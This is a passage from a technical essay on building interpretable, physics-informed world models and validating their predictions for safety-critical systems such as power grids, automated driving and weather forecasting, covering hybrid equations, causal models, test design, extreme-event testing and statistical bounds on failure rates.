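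PIWM was tested on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a small racing car, with 60,000 recorded runs for each task. Over rollouts of 30 steps, it made smaller errors than two ordinary sequence models, whose errors grew quickly. For the pole and the spacecraft, its estimates of the simulator's parameters were also close to the true values. The most accurate version overall used one network to compress images and a second to translate the result into physical quantities.

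PIWM had a suitable equation from the start and the sequence models did not, so the comparison is stronger evidence for the value of correct physics than for the value of named variables. The rough labels were also easier to learn from than many real ones, because the researchers made them by adding random errors that were as likely to be high as low, and such errors largely cancel over thousands of examples. A sensor that always reads 2% high would shift the latent variable by 2%, and the error would be hard to notice because the variable would still have the physical quantity's name.

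The rest of the state, $z_v$, has no assigned meaning. Mao and colleagues expect it to capture whatever the equation omits, including moving objects, so the model could represent a pedestrian in a part of the state that nobody can interpret.

### The four principles and their test

Peper and colleagues propose four rules for designing such models:

1. **Give each part of the latent state its own job.** A driving model might have one part for the vehicle's own motion, one for its interactions with other road users, and one for everything else.
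2. **Make the state change when the meaning of the scene changes, and only then.** If the vehicle moves one metre to the left, its position should change by one metre. If a cloud passes, nothing should change. Formally, for a change $f$ to the image and the matching change $g$ to the state, the encoder should satisfy $e(f(o)) = g(e(o))$.
3. **Use whatever labels exist.** Training can combine exact measurements, rough ranges and the knowledge that objects move smoothly.
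4. **Generate the output in separate pieces.** Several small decoders, each drawing one region of the image, should be easier to verify than one large decoder.

The researchers tried each rule on the pole and spacecraft tasks. Their baseline already had a few named variables, so the tests measured what each rule added beyond naming. The first rule reduced errors in long rollouts, and the second reduced errors at every rollout length they tried. Applying the third rule by estimating velocity from successive positions also helped.

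The fourth rule made the decoder smaller but less accurate. In the spacecraft task, three small decoders had 78% fewer parameters than the single one, but their squared error was 63% higher. Their structural similarity score was 0.63, compared with 0.87 for the single decoder (identical images score 1). The paper calls the quality comparable, which is fair for the pole task, where the similarity scores were 0.997 and 0.996, but not for the spacecraft task.

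The small decoders received the spacecraft's exact physical state, while the large one received its own latent state, whose variables are unnamed. The physical state leaves out the shape of the ground, which differs between runs, and this omission may explain part of the loss. This would be a typical limitation of the approach, since named variables cover only what the designers chose to include.

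The same group at the University of Florida has also tried getting physical knowledge from language models. The university reports that a system built this way, with no task-specific training, predicted safety violations better than standard world models on two benchmarks and about as well as supervised learning. Its summary gives no figures.

### A known equation with a learned correction

PIWM can adjust the parameters of its equation but cannot add a missing effect. A *hybrid* model can, because it adds a neural network to the equation:

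$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{known}(x, u) + g_{learned}(x, u)$$

Here $x$ is the physical state and $u$ the control inputs. Engineers write the first term, and training fits the second to what the first leaves unexplained.

On a power grid, the known term could be the swing equation, which relates frequency to the balance of power:

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\,(p_{gen} - p_{load}) + g_{learned}(x, u)$$

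Both powers are fractions of the grid's rated power. In the earlier low-inertia example, the known term predicts that frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second. If batteries and changes in customers' demand slowed the fall to 0.20 Hz per second in similar past disturbances, the network learns a correction of +0.05 Hz per second.

An engineer can check much of this model. The value of $H$ should match the plants that are running, and both terms are in hertz per second. The engineer can switch off the network to see what the equation predicts alone. The control room can also track the size of the correction. If it is usually near 0.05 hertz per second and one day reaches 0.5, the equation no longer describes the grid well, and operators have a reason to distrust the forecast.

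The network outputs only the total correction of 0.05, so its sources are unclear. Batteries may have contributed 0.04 and customers 0.01. If the network's inputs don't include the batteries' charge, it will predict the same correction when the batteries are empty. The model would then forecast that the frequency will reach 49 Hz in 5 seconds, when it would actually take 4.2.

Even the inertia constant $H$ can lose its physical meaning if training adjusts it together with the network. If the true $H$ is 5, each 1% of lost power makes the frequency fall by 0.05 Hz per second. Training could instead produce an $H$ of 2.5, for which the equation gives a fall of 0.10 Hz per second, and a network that adds 0.05 back. The forecasts would be the same even though $H$ was half its true value.

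The utility can prevent this by calculating $H$ from its plant records and keeping it fixed. Developers can also train the correction to be as small as possible while still fitting the data, as Yin, Le Guen and colleagues did in *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (2021). A hard cap on the correction is simpler. It limits how far the forecast can depart from the equation, but the grid itself can still depart further than the cap allows.

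### Conservation laws as penalties and as structure

When engineers lack a full equation, they may still know a law that every prediction should obey. Generation, for example, must equal demand plus losses. The easy way to use this law is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n^2$$

Here $c_n$ is the imbalance, in megawatts, in the model's prediction for training example $n$. Developers often call a model trained this way *physics-informed*.

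The penalty encourages balance but cannot guarantee it. It applies only to the examples in the sum, and training will leave some imbalance if that lowers the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty is also an average, so a model that balances 999 predictions exactly and is off by 10 megawatts on the last has the same mean squared imbalance, 0.1, as a model that is off by about 0.3 megawatts on every prediction. An operator could ignore the 0.3-megawatt errors, but the 10-megawatt error might occur on the day of a storm.

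A guarantee that generation equals demand plus losses has to come from the model's structure. If the neural network predicts generation and losses, and a line of code subtracts losses from generation to get demand, every prediction balances, including those for conditions outside the training data. The individual numbers can still be wrong, because overestimating generation by 10 megawatts adds 10 megawatts to the calculated demand.

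Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski applied the same idea to energy in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). Their network learns one function $E(q, p)$ of position $q$ and momentum $p$, and the model derives all motion from it:

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial q}$$

By the chain rule, the rate of change of $E$ is:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial q}\frac{\partial E}{\partial p} - \frac{\partial E}{\partial p}\frac{\partial E}{\partial q} = 0$$

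The model conserves whatever $E$ the network learns, even if that $E$ is not the real energy. Calculating the motion in finite time steps also introduces a small drift. A grid constantly gains and loses energy, so its model needs extra terms for supply and losses.

*OneWorld* (He, Ding and Yang, 2026) penalizes a video model for predicting the results of different actions under inconsistent physics. For example, a model may predict the result of a gentle push as if a table were slippery and the result of a hard push as if it were rough, so a planner that compares the two is comparing actions under different physics. The method trains a second network to judge whether several predicted videos could share the same physics, adds its score to the loss, and uses the score again to steer the generation of each video.

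*OneWorld* measured consistency by fitting a simulator's physical settings to each video separately, then to all of them together, and recording how much worse the joint fit was. Across three simulated tasks, its method reduced this gap by 84.3% on average and made predictions slightly more accurate. The gap did not reach zero, as expected, because a penalty discourages inconsistency without ruling it out. Consistent predictions can also be wrong. The driving model that treated every wet road as nearly dry would have passed this test because it made the same mistake for every action. The method also does not make the model readable, since the model's hidden description of the physics need not correspond to named quantities such as friction or mass.

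Developers can write safety rules into the loss in the same way. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* (2026) describes a test in a driving simulator that evaluates every speed and waypoint the planner could have chosen. In a small trial, a model trained only on positive examples reached a very low validation loss but still classified many dangerous choices as safe, a problem the validation loss did not reveal. Adding rule-based terms to the loss substantially reduced these mistakes.

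### Objects and recovered equations

An object-based model stores a separate set of numbers for each object and calculates how each one affects the others:

$$z_i^{next} = f\Big(z_i,\ \sum_{j \ne i} m(z_i, z_j)\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ describes object $i$, and the learned function $m$ calculates the influence of object $j$ on it. An inspector can count the objects and check whether they include the worker beside the machine. The functions $f$ and $m$ are usually still neural networks, so the inspector can see which objects the model represents but not why it predicts that they will move in a particular way.

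A model working from video must first find the objects, and it may miss one or swap two that cross paths. A grid model skips this step because the wiring diagram already lists every substation and line, so the design suits power systems well.

Symbolic regression can make the equations readable too. In the orbital experiment, researchers used it to examine a finished model, but developers can also use the formula it finds as the model itself. One common version starts with a library of candidate terms $\phi_j$, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and looks for a combination in which most of the weights $\xi_j$ are zero:

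$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sum_j \xi_j\,\phi_j(x, u)$$

The resulting formula may fit on one line, but its form depends on the terms in the library. The power that a generator exchanges with the grid varies with the sine of an angle $\delta$. If the library contains only powers of $\delta$, the search might return $\delta - \delta^3/6$. At 0.5 radians, a plausible value in normal operation, this differs from the sine by less than 0.1%. At 2 radians, during a severe disturbance, it gives 0.67 instead of 0.91. Any engineer could read the formula, but a year of records from normal operation would not reveal the error.

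Mao and colleagues included SindyC, a symbolic regression method, in their comparison, and its errors also grew quickly. It had to discover an equation from noisy state estimates, while PIWM started with one. Symbolic regression is therefore most promising where measurements are clean and the equation is unknown. Measurements from a grid are usually clean, but its equations are usually known already.

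### Causal models and interventions

A model with named variables and accurate predictions can still give the wrong answer when someone changes the system. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) uses visibility as an example. A predictive model may learn that collisions are more common when visibility is poor, but a safety engineer needs to know how changing the visibility would affect the risk.

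Invented collision rates, per million kilometres, show the difference:

| | Clear view | Poor view |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 1 | 2 |
| Wet road | 3 | 4 |

Suppose visibility in the training records was poor whenever the road was wet and clear whenever it was dry. A model that uses only visibility learns a rate of 1 when visibility is clear and 4 when it is poor. The operator then fits a sensor that sees through rain. The model predicts that the rate on wet roads will fall to 1, but it falls only to 3 because the road is still slippery.

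A *structural causal model* gives each variable its own equation, which calculates it from its direct causes and some random variation. To represent an intervention, the engineer replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others alone, so setting the view to "clear" leaves a wet road wet. The engineer still cannot calculate the missing rate of 3 from the model, because the records contain no cases of a wet road with a clear view. But the model makes this gap obvious, and the operator can measure the rate on a test track.

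An ordinary world model can also learn the effects of interventions if its training data contain them. Liu and Tian's grid model did so because they replayed each situation under several different actions. A causal model helps most with changes absent from the training data, such as a failed sensor or a new mix of power plants. In *Toward Causal Foundation World Models*, Yang observes that most world models still rely on correlation and assume that the rules governing the environment stay the same. Falling inertia would violate that assumption. *Variational Causal Dynamics* addresses such changes by splitting the transition into separate mechanisms and identifying which ones the model can reuse in a new environment.

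*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors at the University of York, 2026) proposes a causal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links, and covers both the environment and the system's own condition. Engineers could use it to trace a hazard to its causes, derive safety requirements and monitor the system in service. The paper's examples come from automated driving.

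Despite its name, the proposal is closer to a formal description of safe operation than to a model that predicts the next camera image, so it would be used alongside a learned world model. Zou's post began a series that was to continue with an introduction to these models.

Someone also has to specify the causal links, and a missing one produces confident wrong answers. A causal diagram normally has a fixed set of variables, which makes it hard to represent a road that vehicles keep entering and leaving. *Extending Structural Causal Models for Autonomous Embodied Systems* (2024) describes how to represent a changing set of variables and how to model events over time without using ever more memory.

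### Rudin's argument and the reply

In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations and argues that developers of high-stakes systems should stop assuming that accuracy requires a black box. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. She expects such results more generally because, if many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is probably simple.

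Other evidence supports her when the data are a table of meaningful measurements. Wala (2024), in *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, describes a comparison of models by Zschech and colleagues on twelve datasets. Some were *generalised additive models*, which add up one curve per input, so a person can plot, for example, how temperature affects predicted water demand. These models came first on five datasets, and the differences in accuracy were tiny. Wala recommends inherently explainable models for controlling and monitoring infrastructure, but accepts that they generally perform worse on highly complex tasks.

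Critics of Rudin's position start from that concession. A camera image has millions of individually meaningless values, and no short formula can compute a pedestrian's position from them. A model limited to named variables may lose accuracy, as the small spacecraft decoders did, or may fail to account for whatever its designers left out. Rudin replies that interpretable networks exist for images too, such as a bird classifier that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples. But identifying a bird in a still photograph is much easier than predicting what will happen on a street several seconds ahead.

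The measured comparisons do not show a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. PIWM, with physical constraints, predicted better than the sequence models without them, and *OneWorld* became more consistent without losing accuracy. But the orbital model that represented force more clearly made worse long-range forecasts. All of these results come from small or simulated systems, and most of the interpretable models had the advantage of being given a correct equation.

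Rudin's case is strongest for the physical core of a grid model, where the inputs are mostly named measurements and engineers have used the main equations for decades. For a vehicle or a robot, developers can limit the black box to perception and use readable equations for motion. Errors in perception would still affect the predictions. If the encoder places a pedestrian two metres too far away, even a perfect equation will predict the wrong moment of impact, although investigators could see which number was wrong.

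Rudin also proposes that anyone who sells a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. This modest rule would suit infrastructure. For a power grid, the interpretable model could be the swing equation with a small correction. A utility could then see how much accuracy the black box adds, and suppliers would have to build the simpler model if they hadn't already.

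## Testing predictions against the physical system

A utility can test a grid model's predictions even if no one can interpret the model's latent state. The hard part is designing a test that a bad model would fail. A bad model can score well if the test data closely resemble its training data, or if dangerous cases are too rare to affect its average score.

### The decision and the error it can tolerate

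Validation starts with a written statement of the model's intended use, meaning the decision it will inform and under what conditions. Wang and colleagues treat every evaluation as a test of one specific claim. Their example is the claim that a model gives reliable probabilities for where pedestrians will be over the next three seconds, on city routes absent from its training data. Evidence for this claim does not show that the vehicle keeps a safe distance, which also depends on the planner.

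Suppose a control room wants a warning whenever a line will exceed its limit within ten minutes, and its controller treats any predicted load below 95% of the limit as safe. A prediction more than 5 percentage points too low could then hide an overload, while one 5 points too high only wastes money, because the controller cuts cheap generation unnecessarily. The utility should therefore set a separate tolerance for each kind of error and base the stricter one on its safety margin.

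Engineers already have general standards of this kind for conventional simulators. V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for medical devices, has engineers state the question the model will help answer, how heavily the decision will rely on the model, and how serious a wrong decision would be. Heavier reliance and worse consequences call for more evidence. NASA-STD-7009, NASA's standard for models and simulations, has assessors grade a model on several factors, including how its results compare with the real system, the quality of its input data, and its history of use.

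Both standards also ask developers to check that the software solves its equations correctly. A purely learned model has no written equations to solve, so its credibility depends more heavily on comparison with measurements. (Later sections cover the validation rules for grid models and for driving simulators.)

### Holding out whole events

Developers usually set aside part of their data for testing. If they choose random time steps, the test may be far too easy. A six-hour storm with one reading a minute gives 360 readings. If developers randomly hold out 10% of them, almost every test reading will be within a minute or two of a training reading. Grid conditions change little in that time, so the model only has to fill small gaps in a storm it was trained on.

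Holding out the whole storm removes this advantage. Other ways of dividing the data answer other questions:

| Data held out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Random minutes | Filling gaps in familiar events |
| Whole storms or outages | A new event of a familiar kind |
| Whole substations or regions | Equipment absent from training |
| The most recent year | Changes in the grid since training |
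| The strongest events | Conditions worse than any in training |

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting each of these results separately from the result on random data. An average could hide a model's poor performance at new substations if it works well at all the others.

Developers also have to avoid using the test data to make any earlier choice, including which version of the model to keep and where to set its alarm thresholds. A safe arrangement is for someone else to hold the final test set and run the model on it once.

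Splitting the records differently into training and test sets would not have revealed that the grid model ignored inertia, because the records contained no low-inertia days. To find this kind of gap, engineers have to list the conditions they expect in service and check how many of them the data cover. The model's *operating domain* is the range of conditions in which it has passed its tests, and the utility should not rely on the model outside that range.

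### Replaying recorded disturbances

In a replay, the model receives the measurements up to a disturbance and the actions operators took afterwards. It then predicts the whole event in a single rollout. Engineers compare the prediction with the record at each horizon the controller will use, such as one, five and ten minutes.

Long rollouts can reveal differences between models trained for the same short-term goal. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) compares two models that learned to predict the next step in videos of pendulums. Over 400 steps, the typical error in a damped pendulum's angle was 65 degrees for the model based on V-JEPA 2 and 2.6 degrees for the one that also learned the pendulum's mechanics.

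The score should also measure the quantity that matters for safety. Suppose 10,000 replayed intervals include 20 overloads, and the model predicts 5 of these as safe. It could still classify 99.95% of the intervals correctly while missing a quarter of the overloads. A useful report would give the raw counts, the largest underestimates, and the number of false alarms.

The measurements used to test a world model also need checking, because many grids do not meter every line and software estimates the missing loads from nearby measurements. If the model learned from these estimates, testing it against more of them would hide any error it shares with them. Engineers should score the model separately at metered points.

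### Testing what actions do

A model can forecast accurately even if its predictions don't depend on what grid operators do. Operators change little on most days, so a model that predicts the same future for every action would still match most of the records. A model that does account for actions can still get their effects wrong. If operators disconnect customers only in the worst emergencies, the model may learn that blackouts often follow disconnections and wrongly predict that disconnecting customers makes a blackout more likely.

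The simplest check is to keep the starting state fixed, swap the action, and see whether the prediction changes as it should. Wang and colleagues also propose a fuller comparison for planning. Engineers take several candidate actions from the same starting state and evaluate each in the learned model and in an independent reference, such as a trusted simulator or a test site. They then calculate how much worse the learned model's choice is than the best one available:

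$$\text{regret} = U_{ref}(\tau^*) - U_{ref}(\hat\tau)$$

Here $U_{ref}$ is the value of a sequence of actions according to the reference, $\hat\tau$ is the sequence the learned model ranks first, and $\tau^*$ is the best feasible sequence. If the best option would leave a line at 80% of its limit and the model ranks first one that leaves it at 85%, the regret is small and harmless. Because some errors are harmless, engineers should count separately how often the model classifies a dangerous action as safe. They should also check that the list contains a safe action, since ranking the options correctly doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

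This procedure is a recommendation rather than established practice, and it can rarely be carried out on a physical grid. Planned switching and routine generator tests show the effects of mild actions, but the effects of drastic actions usually have to be estimated with a conventional simulator, as they were for Liu and Tian's grid controller.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the model makes predictions from live data while operators or the existing controller continue to run the grid. It records each prediction before the outcome is known, so developers cannot tune it to the answers. Shadow operation also exposes faults that a replay of tidy archived data would miss, such as meter readings that arrive late or out of order.

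Wang and colleagues recommend fixing the model's version and the pass marks before anyone sees the final results. If the model passes, the utility can give it authority in stages, beginning with advice to operators. The utility should decide in advance what will make it return to the previous version or restrict the conditions of use. An update to the model, a sensor or the surrounding software can invalidate earlier results, so engineers have to repeat every test that the change could affect.

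Like any record from the grid, a shadow trial covers only the actions that operators took, so it reveals little about the ones the model would have chosen. Once it has control, the model may also bring the grid into states that operators avoided. A six-month trial may include too few serious disturbances to estimate how often the model fails.

### Tests that need no measurements

Engineers can also check a model's predictions against a known physical law or against each other. These tests don't require a record of what happened, so engineers can run them for conditions that have never occurred, such as the low-inertia days missing from the utility's data.

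#### Conservation and symmetry

A *conservation residual* measures how far a prediction departs from a law such as energy balance. On a grid whose frequency is steady, it is:

$$r = P_{gen} - P_{load} - P_{loss}$$

If a model predicts 1,000 megawatts of generation, 960 of demand and 25 of losses, 15 megawatts are unaccounted for and at least one of the three predictions is wrong. Predictions that balance are weaker evidence that the model is right, because errors can cancel, and they are no evidence if the developers built the balance into the model's structure.

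The residual can still reveal errors that ordinary accuracy does not. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, two versions of a model predicted a damped pendulum's next angle about equally well, but one had 5.9 times the energy-balance error of the other. With a double pendulum, the version that predicted angles slightly better had the larger error in energy. A utility that needs both kinds of accuracy therefore has to test for both.

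A symmetry test changes the input in a way that should change the output predictably. If two identical power lines run side by side, swapping their readings and any actions on them should swap their predicted loads. The test checks whether $f(Sx, Sa) = S f(x, a)$, where $f$ is the model, $S$ is the swap, $x$ is the readings and $a$ is the actions. The engineer has to be sure that the symmetry is real, because a line that has just carried a heavy load is hotter than the other.

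#### One long step and two short ones

A model that accepts different time steps should give the same answer for one ten-minute step as for two five-minute steps. For a system with no outside influences, the rule is:

$$f_{s+t}(x) = f_t\big(f_s(x)\big)$$

If the long step predicts that a line will reach 98% of its limit and the two short steps predict 90%, engineers know that at least one prediction is wrong by 4 percentage points or more, even before they see what the line does.

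*Semigroup Consistency as a Diagnostic for Learned Physics Simulators* (Shikhman, 2026) tested this check on small networks that predict heat spread and simple fluid flow in one dimension. Predictions with larger mismatches tended to have larger rollout errors, with a rank correlation of 0.635 (95% confidence interval 0.621 to 0.649) across all networks and equations combined. Within each combination of network and equation, the correlation on ordinary test data was only 0.14 to 0.59. The check may therefore be better at comparing models than at finding one model's bad predictions.

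Training a network to reduce the mismatch did not reliably improve it. In one heat model, the average mismatch fell from 0.102 to 0.078 while the rollout error rose from 0.814 to 0.928. Shikhman notes that a large mismatch is a warning, but a perfectly self-consistent model can still solve the wrong equation.

The test must be modified for a grid model. Both calculations must use the same control actions and weather, or a mismatch may come from the inputs. The state passed from the first short step to the second must also include everything that affects the grid's future behavior, such as how long a line has been overloaded.

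#### Checking a prediction before acting on it

A controller could run a similar check on each prediction before acting. In *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?*, Barak Or (2026) tried several such checks on recordings of a tool pushing a T-shaped block. Each 3.2-second sequence contained only the tool's positions and the position commands it received. The test used 700 unaltered sequences and 5,250 with changes to either the positions or the commands, such as delaying the movement or reversing the order of some commands.

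The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen altered sequence scored higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A check that does no better than chance would get 0.5, and a perfect check would get 1.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with a learned one-step model | 0.982 |
| The same disagreement, scaled by the spread among five copies of the model | 0.972 |
| Highest of three scores: positions, commands, scaled disagreement | 0.957 |
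| Spread among the five copies alone | 0.828 |
| Unusual changes in position alone | 0.592 |

Combining the checks was worse than using the best one alone, because a high score on a weak check can raise a false alarm. The test also favoured the best check, a one-step model, because every alteration made the positions disagree with the commands, which such a model can detect. The position check could not detect an altered command.

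The experiment does not answer the question in the paper's title, because its labels recorded whether a sequence had been altered, not whether a robot could carry it out. Some of the altered movements may have been possible. The paper makes no claim of physical feasibility. It also defines a test for systems with control actions that compares one long step with two short ones, but the test has not been tried on such systems because the long-range model accepted only full 32-step sequences.

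### Events stronger than any in training

A grid operator most needs a forecast when conditions are worse than any on record. To test whether a model can predict such conditions, researchers can remove the strongest events from its training data, retrain it, and see whether it predicts those events. AI weather models are the best-documented case because decades of global records are available.

#### The missing cyclones

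*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested FourCastNet, a model that predicts the atmosphere in six-hour steps. The researchers removed every training sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant every cyclone of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data. A control version lost the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones. The researchers trained five copies of each of five versions, for a total of 25 models.

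They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The control version forecast them fairly well. The version trained without strong cyclones typically predicted pressures no lower than about 980 hectopascals, and when a forecast began with the storm already strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. A forecaster relying on it would have prepared for a moderate hurricane, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

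Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem, because all versions were about equally accurate for global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones. Checking the balance between wind and pressure, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for GraphCast, also failed to distinguish the good versions from the bad, because both got it wrong near the storm's centre.

The models could learn from similar events elsewhere. When researchers removed strong cyclones in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the models still forecast strengthening storms in that ocean. The training data always included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these form by a different mechanism and did not help. Whether an event is new to a model therefore depends on its mechanism as well as on whether one measurement exceeds its past range.

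#### Evidence for extrapolation

Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Zhang who led the Stanford brief) reported that GraphCast and two other AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken, and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, dispute the conclusion that AI models cannot extrapolate. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If temperatures of 38 and 44 degrees are equally likely, it predicts 41. Its forecasts will look too low in a test that includes only days that reached 44, even if they match the average perfectly.

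Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI systems that predict a range of outcomes against the leading physics-based system on land records set in 2022. Their main score penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based system at the level of the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. Results for cold were also mostly good, but those for wind were mixed, and one AI system scored 29% worse than the physics-based one.

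The gain for extreme heat came mostly from fewer false alarms. The physics-based system predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Only 28 local readings reached that level, probably from a smaller number of heatwaves. On those readings, Google's WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physics-based system. A utility would want both the overall score and the score on those readings, because a model can improve its average by predicting fewer emergencies.

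For temperature records in 2020, AI models were more accurate than a physics-based model when the researchers used one reconstruction of the weather as the reference, and less accurate when they used another. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that AI models also had an advantage on record heat when forecasts were compared with weather-station data, at least if the models had been adjusted to current forecasting data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds improvements in several aspects of forecasts for 178 tropical cyclones.

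These newer results are consistent with the experiment on missing cyclones because they come from an easier test. A record for one town in one month may be ordinary weather somewhere else in the training data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge. The paper on record heat also says that its results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. Researchers have not yet tested the newer systems after removing every comparable event worldwide from the training data. FourCastNet is an early model that gives single forecasts, and it is uncertain whether systems trained differently would fail in the same way. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) attributes the underestimation of records to the training objective rather than the network's design, so a utility could not assume that a newer design had solved the problem.

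A utility could run the same experiment by removing the worst disturbances from its training data, training a test copy on the rest and comparing it with a control. It could then train the final model on all the data. This may take considerable computing time, since each copy of FourCastNet took about a week to train on four high-end processors. Unlike tests on familiar events, the experiment would show how the model behaves outside its training data.

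### What a record without failures proves

Suppose a model passes every test. If each trial is independent and has the same probability of failure $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean record at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

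After 1,000 replays with no dangerous error, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. On a grid with 50 disturbances a year, that rate would mean about one dangerous error every seven years. After a shadow trial with 25 disturbances and no dangerous error, the rate could be as high as about 12%.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If the 1,000 replays came from only 40 storms, they may count as little more than 40 trials, and the bound would be closer to 7.5%. Trials on mild days also give little evidence about performance on severe days.

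For very rare harms, the rule requires a very large amount of evidence. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how much is needed for road deaths. With human drivers, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars travelling at 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to do this. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

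Developers may also change the software many times during those years, so the earlier miles may not be valid evidence about the current version. They can collect evidence much faster on more frequent events, such as injuries or hard braking, but this helps only to the extent that a lower rate of these events predicts a lower rate of deaths.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can repeat a rare situation thousands of times. Suppose a car meets a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck once every million miles. If 30,000 simulated encounters end safely, the failure rate in the simulator is at most 1 in 10,000 encounters. That implies at most 0.01 deaths per 100 million miles from this hazard, if every failure is fatal. Collecting the same number of encounters on the road would take 30 billion miles.

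The calculation assumes that the simulator is always right. Let $\delta$ be the probability that an encounter ends safely in the simulator but not in reality. Then:

$$p_{real} \le p_{sim} + \delta$$

Only physical tests can establish $\delta$. If engineers reproduce 300 encounters on a test track and the outcomes always match the simulator's, the rule of three gives a $\delta$ of at most 1%. The limit for this hazard is then about 1 death per 100 million miles, which is a hundred times the figure from simulation alone and close to the human rate for all causes. Running a million more simulations would barely change this limit. If all 300 track tests ended safely, the tests alone would give almost the same limit.

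Simulation provides much stronger evidence when engineers compare measurements instead of pass-or-fail outcomes. Suppose the simulated stopping distance was within 1 metre of the real one in every track test, and the car stopped with at least 5 metres to spare in every simulated encounter. For the simulator to have missed a collision, its error would have to be at least five times larger than any measured on the track. This argument still relies on the track tests resembling the remaining encounters. A simulator that is accurate on dry roads may be wrong on wet ones, like the model that understated skidding.

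Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the simulator with physical records for the variables and time horizons the safety claim covers, and checking whether any differences would change the chosen action. Simulation also covers only the hazards someone has thought to include.

### What current benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks let buyers compare models without running their own trials. Most of them test general scenes or robot tasks:

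| Benchmark | What it measures |
|---|---|
| VBench | Visual quality, smoothness and match to the prompt |
| VideoPhy, PhyGenBench | Everyday physical common sense in generated video |
| WorldModelBench | How well video generators serve as world models, including their physics |
| WorldScore | Control, quality and movement in generated worlds |
| WorldArena | Visual quality, and usefulness for training, testing and planning robot behaviour |
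| LIBERO | How well robots complete simulated handling tasks |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical use. They write that leading models still break basic physical rules, and that a model can score well even if it reasons poorly about physics or fails when conditions change. They also argue that tests should fit the model's function. A model used for concept art may only need to produce pictures that look right, while one used to plan infrastructure must have correct geometry and physics. Until better methods exist, they want existing safety regimes to keep requiring rigorous field tests.

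Two of the brief's co-authors, Fei-Fei Li and Jiajun Wu, helped create WorldScore, so the criticism covers their own work. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their survey, which found no resource that used one definition of a hazard to measure whether a model's internal state was valid, whether the model ranked alternative actions correctly, and how much physical harm followed.

WorldArena is closer to what a safety assessor needs than a test of video quality, because it measures whether a model is useful for a task. A poor score on any physical benchmark can rule out a model before a utility pays for field tests. But a good score does not show that the model can predict how a power grid behaves, and the audit of Physics-IQ showed that even benchmark scores for general physics can be unreliable.

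Weather forecasting is the best argument against rejecting all benchmarks. WeatherBench 2 compares forecasts from many AI and physics-based systems with the same records of past weather, and those systems predict quantities that forecasters use every day. This comparison is much closer to validating a model for its intended use than scoring a generated video is. But the FourCastNet version that failed on every strong cyclone had normal scores for global accuracy, so a shared benchmark would also need to include withheld extreme events before a forecaster could rely on it for the worst storms.

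## Uncertainty estimates, formal bounds and independent protection

A model that passes every test could still make a dangerous error every few years, so a utility also needs ways to limit the harm when its model is wrong. It can attach a margin of error to each prediction, prove in advance that the model's outputs stay within certain bounds, or install a simpler device that overrides the model near a limit. All three are hard to apply to a grid with low inertia.

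### Randomness and ignorance

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the world itself. For example, a cloud may or may not cross a solar farm in the next minute. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance, for example of a type of storm missing from its training records. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) explains that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

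Operators can prepare for the cloud by keeping spare generation ready. If the model was trained on too little data from certain conditions, they should collect more or stop relying on its forecasts in those conditions.

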